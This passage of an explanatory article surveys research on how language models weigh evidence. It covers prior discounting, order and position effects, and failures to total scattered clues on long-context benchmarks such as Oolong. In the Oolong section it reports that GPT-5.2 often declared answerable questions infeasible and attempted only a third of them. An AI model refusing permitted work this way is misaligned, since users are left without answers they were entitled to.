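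Giving the earlier odds a weight of 0.4 can reverse a decision. Suppose a model gives 127 a probability of 90% and 137 a probability of 10%, and the message should multiply the odds of 137 by 3. Under Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of 127 fall from 9 to 3, so its probability is still 75%. With a weight of 0.4, the earlier odds shrink from 9 to 9^0.4 = 2.4. Dividing by 3 leaves 0.8, a probability of 45%, and the model switches to the wrong answer.

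Every model also gave its earlier view less weight when a tool supplied the answer than when a user did. The weight was between 0.00 and 0.44 for tools and between 0.30 and 0.85 for users. User messages that said "my calculator showed" persuaded all nine models more often than those that said "I believe the answer is", although a person who wants to mislead a model can write either phrase just as easily.

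A strong push from the message can be correct. If a calculator is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over 999 other numbers, a report of 137 should multiply the odds of 137 against any other particular number by about 9,000. Most of the measured pushes were at least this large or not much smaller. w is a better test than the size of the push because it should be 1 for any source with independent errors, whether the source is good or bad.

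A lower weight is defensible mainly because the models' initial views were snap judgements, and often bad ones. On 77% to 96% of the eligible problems, depending on the model, the model's most frequent wrong answer had more support than the right one before any message arrived. Discounting such views is sensible for the same reason that half-sized updates helped in the fraud example. A weaker defence is that if a source tends to make the same mistakes as the model, the model should especially discount the wrong answers it is prone to give. But a calculator is unlikely to share a language model's mistakes, and the weight was lowest for tools.

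However, the discount was not well targeted. On problems that a model almost never solved alone, seeing a wrong answer close to the right one raised the success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems that a model usually got right, the same kind of message cut the success rate from 76% to 22% in one comparison. Gemma 4 31B was up to 26 percentage points less accurate than a Bayesian reasoner that starts from the same probabilities.

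A low w also explains how models can underreact and overreact at once. In Imran and colleagues' experiment, models updated less than their likelihoods required, so they gave too little weight to the evidence. Kawada and Kellis's models gave too little weight to their priors. The same model can make both mistakes, much as a person can underrate a medical test and also forget how rare the disease is.

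The second fault can be detected without knowing any likelihoods. A rational agent can't predict which way its belief will move, because if it could, it should have changed the belief already. A model that keeps shrinking its earlier view violates this principle, since its confident beliefs drift toward 50% whatever the evidence is. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used the principle to examine reasoning models that chose a series of experiments. The models overreacted to new results rather than clinging to their prior views, and drew more information from those results than a rational agent would.

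### Two messages count for less than their sum

If the formula applies each time a message arrives, the first message becomes part of the "earlier view" when the second arrives, and it shrinks too. Suppose a model starts undecided between two answers and receives two independent messages, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 for the same answer. Under Bayes' rule, the odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. With a weight of 0.4 on the earlier view, the first message counts for 40% of its log-odds after the second arrives, so the odds are 3^1.4 = 4.7 to 1, a probability of 82%.

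Kawada and Kellis tested this with pairs of messages on the arithmetic problems. In all nine models, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. The shortfall was between 39% and 71% of the first message's effect, and mostly somewhat smaller than the formula predicted. The second message's effect depended on the model's belief after the first message and hardly at all on its initial belief, which supports the idea that the model applies the same rule again. It also means the later message weighs more. When the second message was an exact copy of the first, most models discounted it much more heavily, as they should.

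The shortfall is justified if the two messages share a source. But the formula gives the same discount to independent messages, which would be a serious error with many weak items. The experiments covered only two messages, but if the formula also held for the ten fraud clues, the clues' weights would add up to 1.67 instead of 10. The prior's weight would be 0.4^10, or about one ten-thousandth, so the 1% base rate would have almost no effect. The model would end at 66% instead of 37%, and it would also end at 66% from a prior of 10% or 50%. This pattern resembles the coin experiments by Gupta and colleagues, in which models also multiplied the weight of older evidence by a constant factor.

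### Rejecting an answer and then using it

A model can also recognise that a proposed answer is wrong and adopt it anyway. Kawada and Kellis showed this most clearly with logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, and a condition holds if at least one of its three parts is true. Checking a proposed solution only requires going through the list.

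The researchers gave each model solutions that violated at least one condition. When they asked whether a solution was valid and let the model write out its work, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of these solutions. When they asked the same models to solve the puzzle and suggested the same wrong solutions, the models adopted between 93% and 100% of the ones they had rejected, and Qwen3 32B adopted all of them after rejecting every one.

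These figures overstate how well the models could detect errors. The test with written work contained only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything invalid would have got a perfect score. A separate test on single conditions included valid cases, and eleven models had balanced accuracies of 67% to 100%, so most could check a single condition. But when the models had to give a one-word verdict on a whole solution, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. They could detect the error if they worked through the conditions, but apparently didn't do so when asked to give a solution. Many also had no better solution to give. Ministral 3B, for instance, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles on its own.

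Results from physics and biology problems support the same conclusion. The models could write out their work before answering, but ten of the twelve typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens available. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and problem type, they adopted more than 80% of the wrong answers that they had rejected when asked. Gemma 4 31B was the exception, adopting wrong answers 93% of the time when it had to answer at once, 45% when it wrote relatively little, and 21% when it wrote the most.

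A model can also detect an error internally without acting on it. Kawada and Kellis could read from the internal activity of both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B whether a proposed sum had the right last digit, which is a quick clue to whether the sum is correct. Artificially strengthening this signal changed Gemma's answers but barely changed Llama's, although the signal was at least as clear in Llama. When they altered Llama's internal state so that it gave a different answer, and then asked whether the proposed value was correct, its verdict changed to match the new answer. A model can therefore settle on an answer first and then produce a matching explanation of how it weighed the evidence.

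The problem may be smaller in stronger models and more familiar tasks. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) compared models' reported beliefs with their decisions in medical diagnosis and found only small discrepancies for the strongest models. In the older tests from *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions*, models often made prediction-market bets that contradicted their own stated probabilities.

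### Twenty-five facts for and twenty-five against

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches datasets for surprising hypotheses, meaning those about which a model changes its mind when it sees the results. To measure belief before and after the evidence, the system asks GPT-4o up to 30 times whether a hypothesis is true and counts the answers. In a test with 25 facts in favour of a hypothesis and 25 against it, GPT-4o's belief reportedly moved from 0.96 to 0.51. If the two sides were equally strong, they should have cancelled and left the belief at 0.96. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and OpenAI has replaced it several times since, so the result may not hold for current models.

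If all fifty facts are independent, new to the model and equally strong, the right answer is 0.96. Each fact against the hypothesis cancels one in favour, so the log likelihood ratios sum to zero and the posterior equals the prior. An answer near 0.5 would then be an error, because the model would have treated balanced evidence as a reason to be undecided and ignored its strong prior.

But the supporting and opposing facts need not be equally strong. Moving from a belief of 0.96 (odds of 24 to 1) to 0.51 (about 1.04 to 1) is correct if the evidence as a whole counts against the hypothesis by a factor of 23. Over 25 pairs of facts, that is a factor of only 1.13 per pair. For example, 0.51 would be right if each supporting fact favoured the hypothesis by a factor of 1.5 and each opposing fact counted against it by a factor of 1.7. Hardly anyone could notice that difference by reading the facts.

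The model may also have already known the 25 supporting facts and based its initial 0.96 on them, in which case they should not count a second time. Only the 25 opposing facts would then be new. At a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each against the hypothesis, they should have lowered the probability to about 0.1%, so the model would have updated far too little. The right answer could have been 96%, 51% or 0.1%, depending on what the facts were.

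Both the 0.96 and the 0.51 come from repeated sampling, so the 0.96 is compatible with a much weaker underlying belief. AutoDiscovery's standard formula for the later belief also pools the answers from before and after the evidence. If a model answers "true" 30 times before the evidence and "false" 30 times after it, the formula gives 0.50. If the 0.51 came from this formula, GPT-4o's answers had switched almost completely from "true" to "false".

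The law proposed by Kawada and Kellis could explain an answer near 50%, because a prior that loses weight with every fact would have vanished long before the fiftieth. One could test this by leading a model to start from different beliefs, say 20% and 96%, and giving it the same fifty facts each time. The two final answers would differ if the model updates soundly, but would be nearly the same if it forgets its prior.

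## Does it matter where in the text the evidence stands?

If a model gives its earlier view less weight each time it reads a new fact, early facts count for less than late ones, and the same fifty facts in a different order would lead to a different answer. Under Bayes' rule, order makes no difference, because the sum of the log likelihood ratios is the same in any order. This is true even when the facts depend on one another, because order then changes how much each fact adds but not the total. Order should affect the answer only when it is itself evidence, as when a witness changes her story after meeting a lawyer.

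A model can break this rule in two ways. It can overlook an item because of its position, or it can take in every item but give some more weight because of their position. These failures need different experiments, since a model that can find any sentence on request may still draw different conclusions from the same sentences in another order.

### Finding one passage among twenty

The best-known experiment on overlooked items, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), is old by the standards of the field. The researchers gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant. The researchers varied the position of the passage with the answer and counted how often the model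 answered correctly. The table shows the results with 20 passages, along with the scores when a model received no passages or only the one with the answer.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Right one only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76% | 57% | 54% | 55% | 63% | 56% | 88% |
| Claude 1.3 | 60% | 56% | 57% | 57% | 60% | 48% | 76% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 54% | 52% | 52% | 53% | 56% | 32% | 82% |
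| LongChat-13B | 69% | 57% | 55% | 53% | 55% | 35% | 83% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo shows the U-shaped curve that gave the paper its title. Psychologists find the same shape when people recall a list of words, and they call the advantage of the first items primacy and that of the last items recency. With the answer in tenth place, GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse than with no passages. LongChat gained little when the answer came last, and Claude's scores varied by only 4 points across positions. For Claude and MPT, the nineteen distracting passages lowered accuracy much more than a bad position did. Claude scored 76% with the right passage alone, but at most 60% when the distracting passages were included.

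Liu and colleagues also gave models a simpler task, which was to find the partner of a given string in a list of up to 300 pairs of random character strings. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect wherever the pair was in the list, while a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo for longer inputs fell to 46% in the worst case. Stating the wanted string before the list as well as after it raised that score to 100%. This hardly helped with the Wikipedia questions, where a model has to recognise a relevant passage instead of matching characters. Weak evidence is more like the Wikipedia questions, because the wording of a faint clue doesn't show that it is one.

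Later tests found other patterns. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long inputs, placed the relevant fact at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start, although some, such as Llama 3, still tended to do better with facts at the start.

Much shorter texts produced the opposite pattern. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) gave six models up to 50 single-fact sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked for an account of the topic. The answers drew most on the first quarter of the sentences and least on the last. Shuffling the sentences changed the distribution by only about 5%, so the placement of important facts early in encyclopedia articles does not explain the pattern. The two reasoning models, o3 and Qwen 3 235B,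 showed the same pattern, but took about 55% of their answers from the text, compared with 70% to 75% for most of the others.

The models may still have been able to find the later sentences, since a model that works through a text in order and stops once its answer seems long enough would also leave out the end. When Tao and colleagues told Llama 3.2 90B to draw evenly on all parts of the text, its answers became much more balanced, which suggests that the imbalance came more from how the model writes answers than from failing to read the later parts. The imbalance still does harm when someone judges a case from a model's summary of the case file.

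Order also mattered when part of the text was false. Tao and colleagues gave the models 20 sentences, half of them with the names of people or places swapped. 74% of Llama 3.2 90B's answer came from the text when the true sentences came first, compared with 64% when the false ones did. For GPT-4o the difference was less than 3 percentage points.

Uneven reading does the most harm when the evidence is grouped by the side it supports. Suppose a file lists ten clues that a customer committed fraud, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and then ten equally strong clues that she didn't. If all are independent, the two sides cancel. A model that uses eight of the first ten and five of the last ten counts three more clues for fraud than against it, which raises the probability of fraud from 50% to 77%. Nobody would notice this error from the answer, because missing a weak clue only shifts a probability,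 whereas missing the only relevant passage often produces a visibly wrong reply.

The sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3 several times. But a high overall score on a newer retrieval test would not prove that the effect has gone unless the testers also report scores by position. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 61% over the five positions, though its scores in the table ranged from 54% to 76%. Tests that hide several facts in one text come closer to testing whether a model pools evidence, but they too measure only whether it finds the facts.

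### The same evidence in another order

To study order apart from retrieval, researchers use observations whose order carries no information. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if all its orderings are equally probable. Tosses of a single coin are exchangeable, since three heads and then a tail are as likely as a tail and then three heads. De Finetti's theorem implies that, under mild conditions, a forecaster who treats the tosses as exchangeable predicts exactly like someone who starts with a prior over the coin's bias and updates it by Bayes' rule. A model whose predictions depend on the order of the tosses therefore cannot be updating such a prior correctly.

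Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Suppose a model predicts the next toss, invents a toss in line with that prediction, and then predicts again. The invented toss contains no news, so on average the prediction should stay the same. For an exact reasoner it does. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the probability of heads is 2/3. An invented head raises it to 5/7 and an invented tail lowers it to 4/7, which gives

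2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

The researchers showed models 50 tosses, repeatedly had them generate 25 or 100 more, and compared the results with those of an exact Bayesian predictor. Over 25 tosses, most models' results stayed within the range expected from chance, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 tosses, they fell outside that range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

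Falck and colleagues conclude that models do not learn from examples in a prompt as Bayes' rule prescribes. Their long runs support this only weakly, because a model can weigh the evidence perfectly and still derail at some later step. If the chance of derailing is 1% at each step, 22% of runs derail within 25 steps and 63% within 100. Falck and colleagues recognise this problem and rely mostly on short runs.

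A model can also pass the test while favouring recent tosses. One that always gave the newest toss a weight of 10% and its previous prediction a weight of 90% would satisfy the martingale property exactly. Yet starting from a 50% prediction of heads, a head and then a tail would leave it at 49.5%, while a tail and then a head would leave it at 50.5%. The test can therefore miss the kind of forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found with coins.

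Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, varied the order of the evidence. They showed Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models a list of labelled examples, such as sentences marked positive or negative, and asked for the label of a new one. One list began with normal labels and ended with swapped ones, another did the reverse, and a third alternated. When all three lists contained equal numbers of normal and swapped labels, an ideal learner, as Kossen and colleagues define it, would have made the same predictions from each. The models instead favoured whichever kind of labelling was closest to the question.

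It is debatable whether giving more weight to later examples is a mistake. A reader who sees the labels switch halfway through may reasonably conclude that the rule has changed and that only the recent examples still apply. Giving more weight to later papers in a case file would be an error, because their order is often arbitrary.

### What order dependence costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate exchangeability but argue that the size of the violation matters more than its existence. Let b be the correct probabilities, q the model's probabilities after one particular ordering, and q̄ the average of q over all orderings. Then

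average of KL(b, q) = KL(b, q̄) + J

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and J, which is never negative, is the extra error from relying on a single ordering. For the ten fraud clues, the correct answer is 37%. If a model answers 25% after one ordering and 49% after another, its answers average exactly 37%. Each single answer has a divergence of about 0.03, and J accounts for all of it.

Chlon and colleagues found that order made little difference to small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that they trained on sequences like coin tosses. Averaged over orderings, the predictions came within about 0.002 bits per toss of a Bayesian benchmark, and for the worst orderings the gap was between 0.005 and 0.010 bits. Order also made little difference to Qwen2.5 7B on a multiple-choice test with eight solved examples in the prompt. Reordering the examples typically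 changed its probability for the right answer by 1.6 percentage points, and averaging over 16 orderings left its accuracy almost unchanged. The effect of order varies by model, however. On questions that came with 3 to 60 passages of evidence, averaging over orderings helped Qwen2.5 7B about ten times as much as Llama 3.1 8B.

The equation does not fully support the title. It holds for any set of predictions, good or bad, so a gain from averaging does not show that the average is Bayesian. Showing that requires comparing the average with the correct posterior, which is possible for coins but not for questions about ordinary documents. An error that is small on average can also be large for one person. If a bank freezes accounts at a 40% probability of fraud, whether the customer in the example keeps access to her money depends on how someone sorted the file.

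### How people react to order

People are sensitive to order too. The psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn proposed a belief-adjustment model, in which a person starts from their current belief and adjusts it for each new item. The adjustment includes a contrast effect. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that the stronger the current belief, the more a negative item lowers it and the less a positive item raises it.

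In a simple version, each supporting clue closes 30% of the gap between the belief and certainty, and each opposing clue lowers the belief by 30% of its current value. Starting from 50%, a supporting clue raises the belief to 65%, and an opposing clue then lowers it to 45.5%. In the reverse order, the belief falls to 35% and then rises to 54.5%, so it ends above 50% only if the supporting clue comes last. Two supporting clues give the same result in either order, even if one is stronger.

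The full model makes the same distinction, predicting recency when people judge mixed evidence step by step but no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this prediction to auditors. Experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed the recency for mixed evidence. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, and it persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task.

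By contrast, the formula that Kawada and Kellis fitted to language models predicts recency even when all the evidence agrees. Suppose a model starts at 50% and shrinks its earlier log-odds to 40% at every message. It would reach 70% after a message with a likelihood ratio of 3 followed by one with a ratio of 1.5, but 78% if the order were reversed. An experiment with two supporting messages of unequal strength could therefore show whether a model's order effects resemble those of people.

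### Where the position curve comes from

Researchers disagree about whether the position curve comes from the network's design or its training. If the design alone produces it, a network with random weights should already have the curve. If training is responsible, the same design should produce different curves after different training.

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, every token collects information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. Most language models use causal masking, which limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. This gives early tokens more influence even before the model has learned anything. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the third token's state contains equal parts of all three. After two layers, it consists of 61% of the first token,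 28% of the second and 11% of the third, because the first token also arrives through the other two.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a general formula for this effect. In a long text and a network with H layers, a token at relative position x (0 for the start and 1 for the end) influences the last token in proportion to

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, every token has equal influence. With two, a token a tenth of the way into the text has more than three times the influence of one in the middle, and influence falls to zero at the end. Residual connections, which carry each token's own content directly to the next layer, restore influence at the end. Together, the two mechanisms produce a U-shaped curve of influence across the text. Chowdhury found this curve in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, both with and without the usual positional encoding,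 the signal that marks each token's position. The trained version of the network still had it.

This is good evidence that a positional bias exists before training, but it does not alone explain the retrieval results. Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change in a token would affect the final state, not whether a model can use the information. The formula also gives the advantage from residual connections only to the very last token, whereas the models in Liu and colleagues' tests benefited from a whole passage near the end. Positional encodings may help to explain the difference. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) proves under certain assumptions that encodings which favour nearby tokens strengthen recency. Its calculation also estimates how strong the residual connections are in each layer. It matched the measured influence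 of tokens in trained models much better than an earlier theory, which left out residual connections and predicted that all influence would end up on the first token.

However, the design alone does not determine the shape. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the smallest Llama 2 model showed only recency while the two larger ones showed a U, although all three use causal masking and residual connections. A U can also appear without causal masking of the input. Flan-UL2, whose input tokens can also attend to later ones, developed a U on inputs longer than its training texts, though its performance varied by only 1.9 points across positions on inputs within that length. Huan and Yuan (2026) conclude from a mathematical analysis in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* that neither causal masking nor residual connections alone force a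 U, because the outcome also depends on the network's weights and on the data.

In a different paper with the same main title, *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested how training affects which parts of a list a model recalls best. They trained two GPT-2 models and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 words. Models that had to recall the whole list started with its first words. Models that had to recall only the last one to seven words did best near the end. When the researchers combined the tasks, the GPT-2 models were most accurate at the start and end of the list and least accurate in the middle. The Llama model recalled nearly everything, but it began its answers from both ends of the list. The models' designs stayed the same across tasks, so the differences between tasks must come from what the models were trained to do.

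Training that rewards recent recall explains recency. Primacy is harder to explain, because training to recall a whole list rewards every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues repeated this task with two other network designs. A recurrent network, which reads one word after another, also started recall with the first words. T5, whose input tokens can see one another in both directions, started at any position with about equal probability. This suggests that primacy requires both a task that depends on distant information and a network that reads in one direction. The networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

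Attention sinks may link the two. In many trained models, the first token attracts most of the attention in some parts of the network even though it carries little meaning. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with these sinks, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped recall curve and recalled less of the entire list, but models that had to recall only the last few words did about as well as before. Disrupting attention to other positions impaired recall only around those positions. The sinks therefore seem to support recall from the whole text, with primacy as a side effect.

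These effects of position depend little on the text's meaning. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much each of ten words contributed to four trained models' predictions of the next word. Scrambling the words barely changed the pattern across positions. Reliance on recent words grew from layer to layer, until the final layer relied almost entirely on the last word. Because the pattern survived scrambling, meaning can't be its main cause, but the preference for certain positions could be either built in or learned.

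Positional encoding seems to matter more for order effects on beliefs than it does in an untrained network. Chlon and colleagues left the text and weights of Qwen2.5 7B unchanged but restarted the position numbers at each example. This reduced the variation between orderings by a factor of 21 but made predictions slightly worse. The same change ruined the model's performance on a task where the first example had a special meaning, because that task depended on the order.

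Chlon and colleagues attribute order dependence to the positional encoding rather than the design of the network, because their small transformers without any encoding showed none. But those transformers pooled their tokens in a way that ignores order before making a prediction. Ordinary language models predict from the last token, and Chowdhury's calculation shows that causal masking alone gives earlier tokens more influence on that token. Changing the encoding can therefore reduce order dependence in such models, but is unlikely to remove it.

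## Can models total up evidence scattered through a long document?

A model could use every part of a text equally well and still fail to pool the evidence in it. Suppose a bank's 300-page file on a customer contains 200 faint clues about fraud. A model needs only one sentence to say when she opened the account, but to say how likely fraud is, it has to find all 200 clues, judge each one and add them up. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* why even counting is harder than finding. A transformer of fixed size can in principle find a matching string in a text of any length, because a single part of its attention mechanism can pick out the match, whereas a count depends on the whole text.

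In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) compared finding one match with finding all of them. They gave models a list of random strings, about 128,000 tokens long, in which exactly one run of five strings met certain conditions. The correct answer was therefore the same whether models were asked for any such run or for all of them, but finding all of them meant checking the entire list to rule out a second run. Most models were much less accurate when asked for all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception and did much better.

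### Oolong

In *OOLONG*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) introduced a test in which most questions depend on a large part of the text. For its synthetic half, they used ten collections of short labelled texts, such as news headlines sorted by topic and app reviews sorted into positive and negative. They drew a random mix of labels, chose examples to match, and gave each example a date and a user number. The model doesn't see the labels, so it has to work them out. It may have to say which topic is most common, how many reviews are positive, or whether a label became more frequent after a certain date.

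Each example is easy on its own. Bertsch and colleagues removed those that two weaker models both got wrong, less than 1% of every collection. The test is hard because it has so many examples. At about 90 tokens per headline, a text of 8,000 tokens (8K) holds about 90 headlines, and one of 128K holds about 1,400.

The other half of the test uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show whose cast improvises games of Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours per episode. The questions are about dice rolls and spells, such as how many rolls an episode contains, and the correct answers come from fans who logged the rolls and spells by hand. Episodes average 55K tokens. Much of the text is banter, and the players sometimes revise an event afterward.

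Labels, dates and names have to match exactly. For numbers, the score is 0.75 to the power of the error, so a count that is off by 2 scores 0.56 and one that is off by 10 scores 0.06. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model | Synthetic, 8K | Synthetic, 32K | Synthetic, 128K | Real, 55K | Real, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
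| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

The models' mistakes in labelling individual examples explain little of the decline. When Bertsch and colleagues put the correct labels into the text, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for long texts. A search tool did not help either, as GPT-5 scored about 16 points lower on single episodes when it had to search the transcript than when it read all of it. A search returns the passages that best match a query, so it can miss some of the evidence needed for a total.

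The scoring rule may account for some of the decline. A 5% error earns more than half a point on a count of 40, where it is an error of 2, but almost nothing on a count of 640, where it is an error of 32. Absolute error is still the right measure for pooling evidence. If a model overlooks five clues that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds are wrong by a factor of 7.6, whether the file contains ten such clues or a thousand.

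Some of the low scores also come from missing answers. At 256K tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit before answering 64% of the synthetic questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. GPT-5.2 often declared the task infeasible and attempted only 32% of the questions at that length, compared with 83% for GPT-5, which largely explains why it scored lower than GPT-5. Oolong gives a low score to both refusals and wrong totals, though a wrong total is arguably worse for a user.

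### Newer models and other tests

A model that is good at retrieving facts from a long document can still be poor at totaling them. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on Oolong's synthetic questions and on RULER, an older test in which 8 of the 13 tasks are searches for planted facts. As the input grew from 10K to 320K tokens, the model's RULER score stayed close to 95%, while its Oolong score fell from 71.8% to 47.9%. Each Oolong score is based on only 30 questions and could easily be off by 9 points, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

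RULER includes some tasks that need the whole text, but a model can fail them and still have a high average score. Sandlund also trained a small model that reads long texts in pieces. At 320K tokens, it found every planted fact and scored 86% on RULER overall, but only 18% on the task of naming the most common words.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that aggregation declined faster with length than any other skill it measured. Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93% at 32K tokens to 61% at 200K. But models can be worse at other skills. A model tested in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored at least 90% on aggregation, but only about 30% at 16K tokens when it had to track a value through six successive changes. Results therefore depend on the number of items and what the model has to do with them.

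In most of these tests, a longer text also makes the question harder, because there is more to add up. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks where more text should help. In one, a model reads a record of rock-paper-scissors games and predicts how the players will move next. Each game is weak evidence about a player's strategy, so an ideal reasoner's predictions would improve with every game. In another, a model reads a chess player's past games and predicts that player's move in a new position.

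On these tasks, some models improved at first as the record grew, but then got worse. At 512K tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored nearly perfectly on recall, but their scores on learning patterns varied widely and were often barely above simple baselines. On several tasks that required tracking changes, such as coins moving between piles, the models did no better than the baselines. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced their models in this comparison, so the scores may be out of date.

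One error in *LEAPS* closely resembles bad evidence pooling. GPT-OSS-120B had to learn from many examples how certain numbers relate to market movements. In two examples the answer seemed to be the last number in the data, so the model adopted this as the rule and ignored the other examples.

### Why an average loses the total

The attention mechanism may explain part of the difficulty. When a token collects information from the others, the network first computes a score e for each of them, which measures how relevant it is. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

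weight of item i = exp(eᵢ) / [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ)]

Finally, the network multiplies the content of each item by its weight and adds the results. Because the weights sum to 1, the total is a weighted average.

An average doesn't show how many items went into it. If all items get equal weight, relevant content makes up 10% of the result whether 5 of 50 items are relevant or 500 of 5,000. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that this prevents a transformer without positional encoding or causal masking from distinguishing the sequence "10" from "1100". Ignoring the irrelevant items doesn't solve the problem, because the average of ten equal fraud clues is the same as a single clue.

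Each item's share of the total weight also shrinks as the text grows. The table shows the combined share of five relevant items, depending on how much more weight each receives than an irrelevant one.

| Weight of a relevant item compared with an irrelevant one | 5 among 50 | 5 among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 times as much | 69% | 2% |
| 2,220 times as much | 99.6% | 69% |

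To keep the share at 69% in the longer text, a relevant item has to score 7.7 higher than an irrelevant one, instead of 3.0 higher. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trained network can't keep widening this gap indefinitely as the text gets longer. If δ is the difference between the highest and lowest score among n items, no item's share can exceed exp(δ)/n. The proof assumes that the tokens come from a finite vocabulary, that the network's weights are fixed, and that every token competes for attention. Under these conditions δ has an upper limit, so every share approaches zero as n grows.

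The theorem concerns texts of unlimited length, and real texts may be too short for it to matter. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in the small model Gemma 2B and found an average of 5.7 and a maximum of 14.8. Among 5,000 tokens, a single token could get at most 5.6% of the weight at the average δ and 99.8% at the maximum. At the maximum δ, it could still get 95% among 128,000 tokens. The most selective parts of a network can therefore put nearly all their weight on one token at the lengths people use today.

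Researchers disagree about how much dilution matters in practice. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes search failures to dilution as the number of documents grows, and tests a softmax with scores multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of that number. *DashAttention* (2026) instead restricts attention to a selection of the tokens, so the theorem's assumptions no longer hold. But *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes most of the loss in long-text retrieval to passages that compete with the right one, not to length itself. If so, evidence pooling would suffer too, since a case file is full of details that resemble clues. Either way, sharper attention reduces dilution but still produces an average rather than a sum.

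### Recovering a count from an average

A network can recover the count if it has something fixed to compare the items with. Suppose a marker that appears once in every text gets as much weight as 100 relevant items, and irrelevant items get none. Then n relevant items get n/(n + 100) of the total weight, a share that rises with n. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes networks that use a marker at the start of the text in this way. Larger counts are harder to tell apart. Going from 5 items to 6 raises the share from 4.8% to 5.7%, but going from 500 to 501 raises it only from 83.33% to 83.36%.

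In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) worked out how large a network's weights must be to reach this precision. If the network computes the count from the average with a linear formula, its answers can't be exact with finite weights. They can be right after rounding, but the weights have to grow with the maximum length. Without the softmax division, every item adds the same fixed amount, as independent clues of equal strength do in log-odds, and the network counts exactly with weights that don't depend on length. These results hold for a single layer with one attention head, no positional encoding and no feed-forward part (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately).

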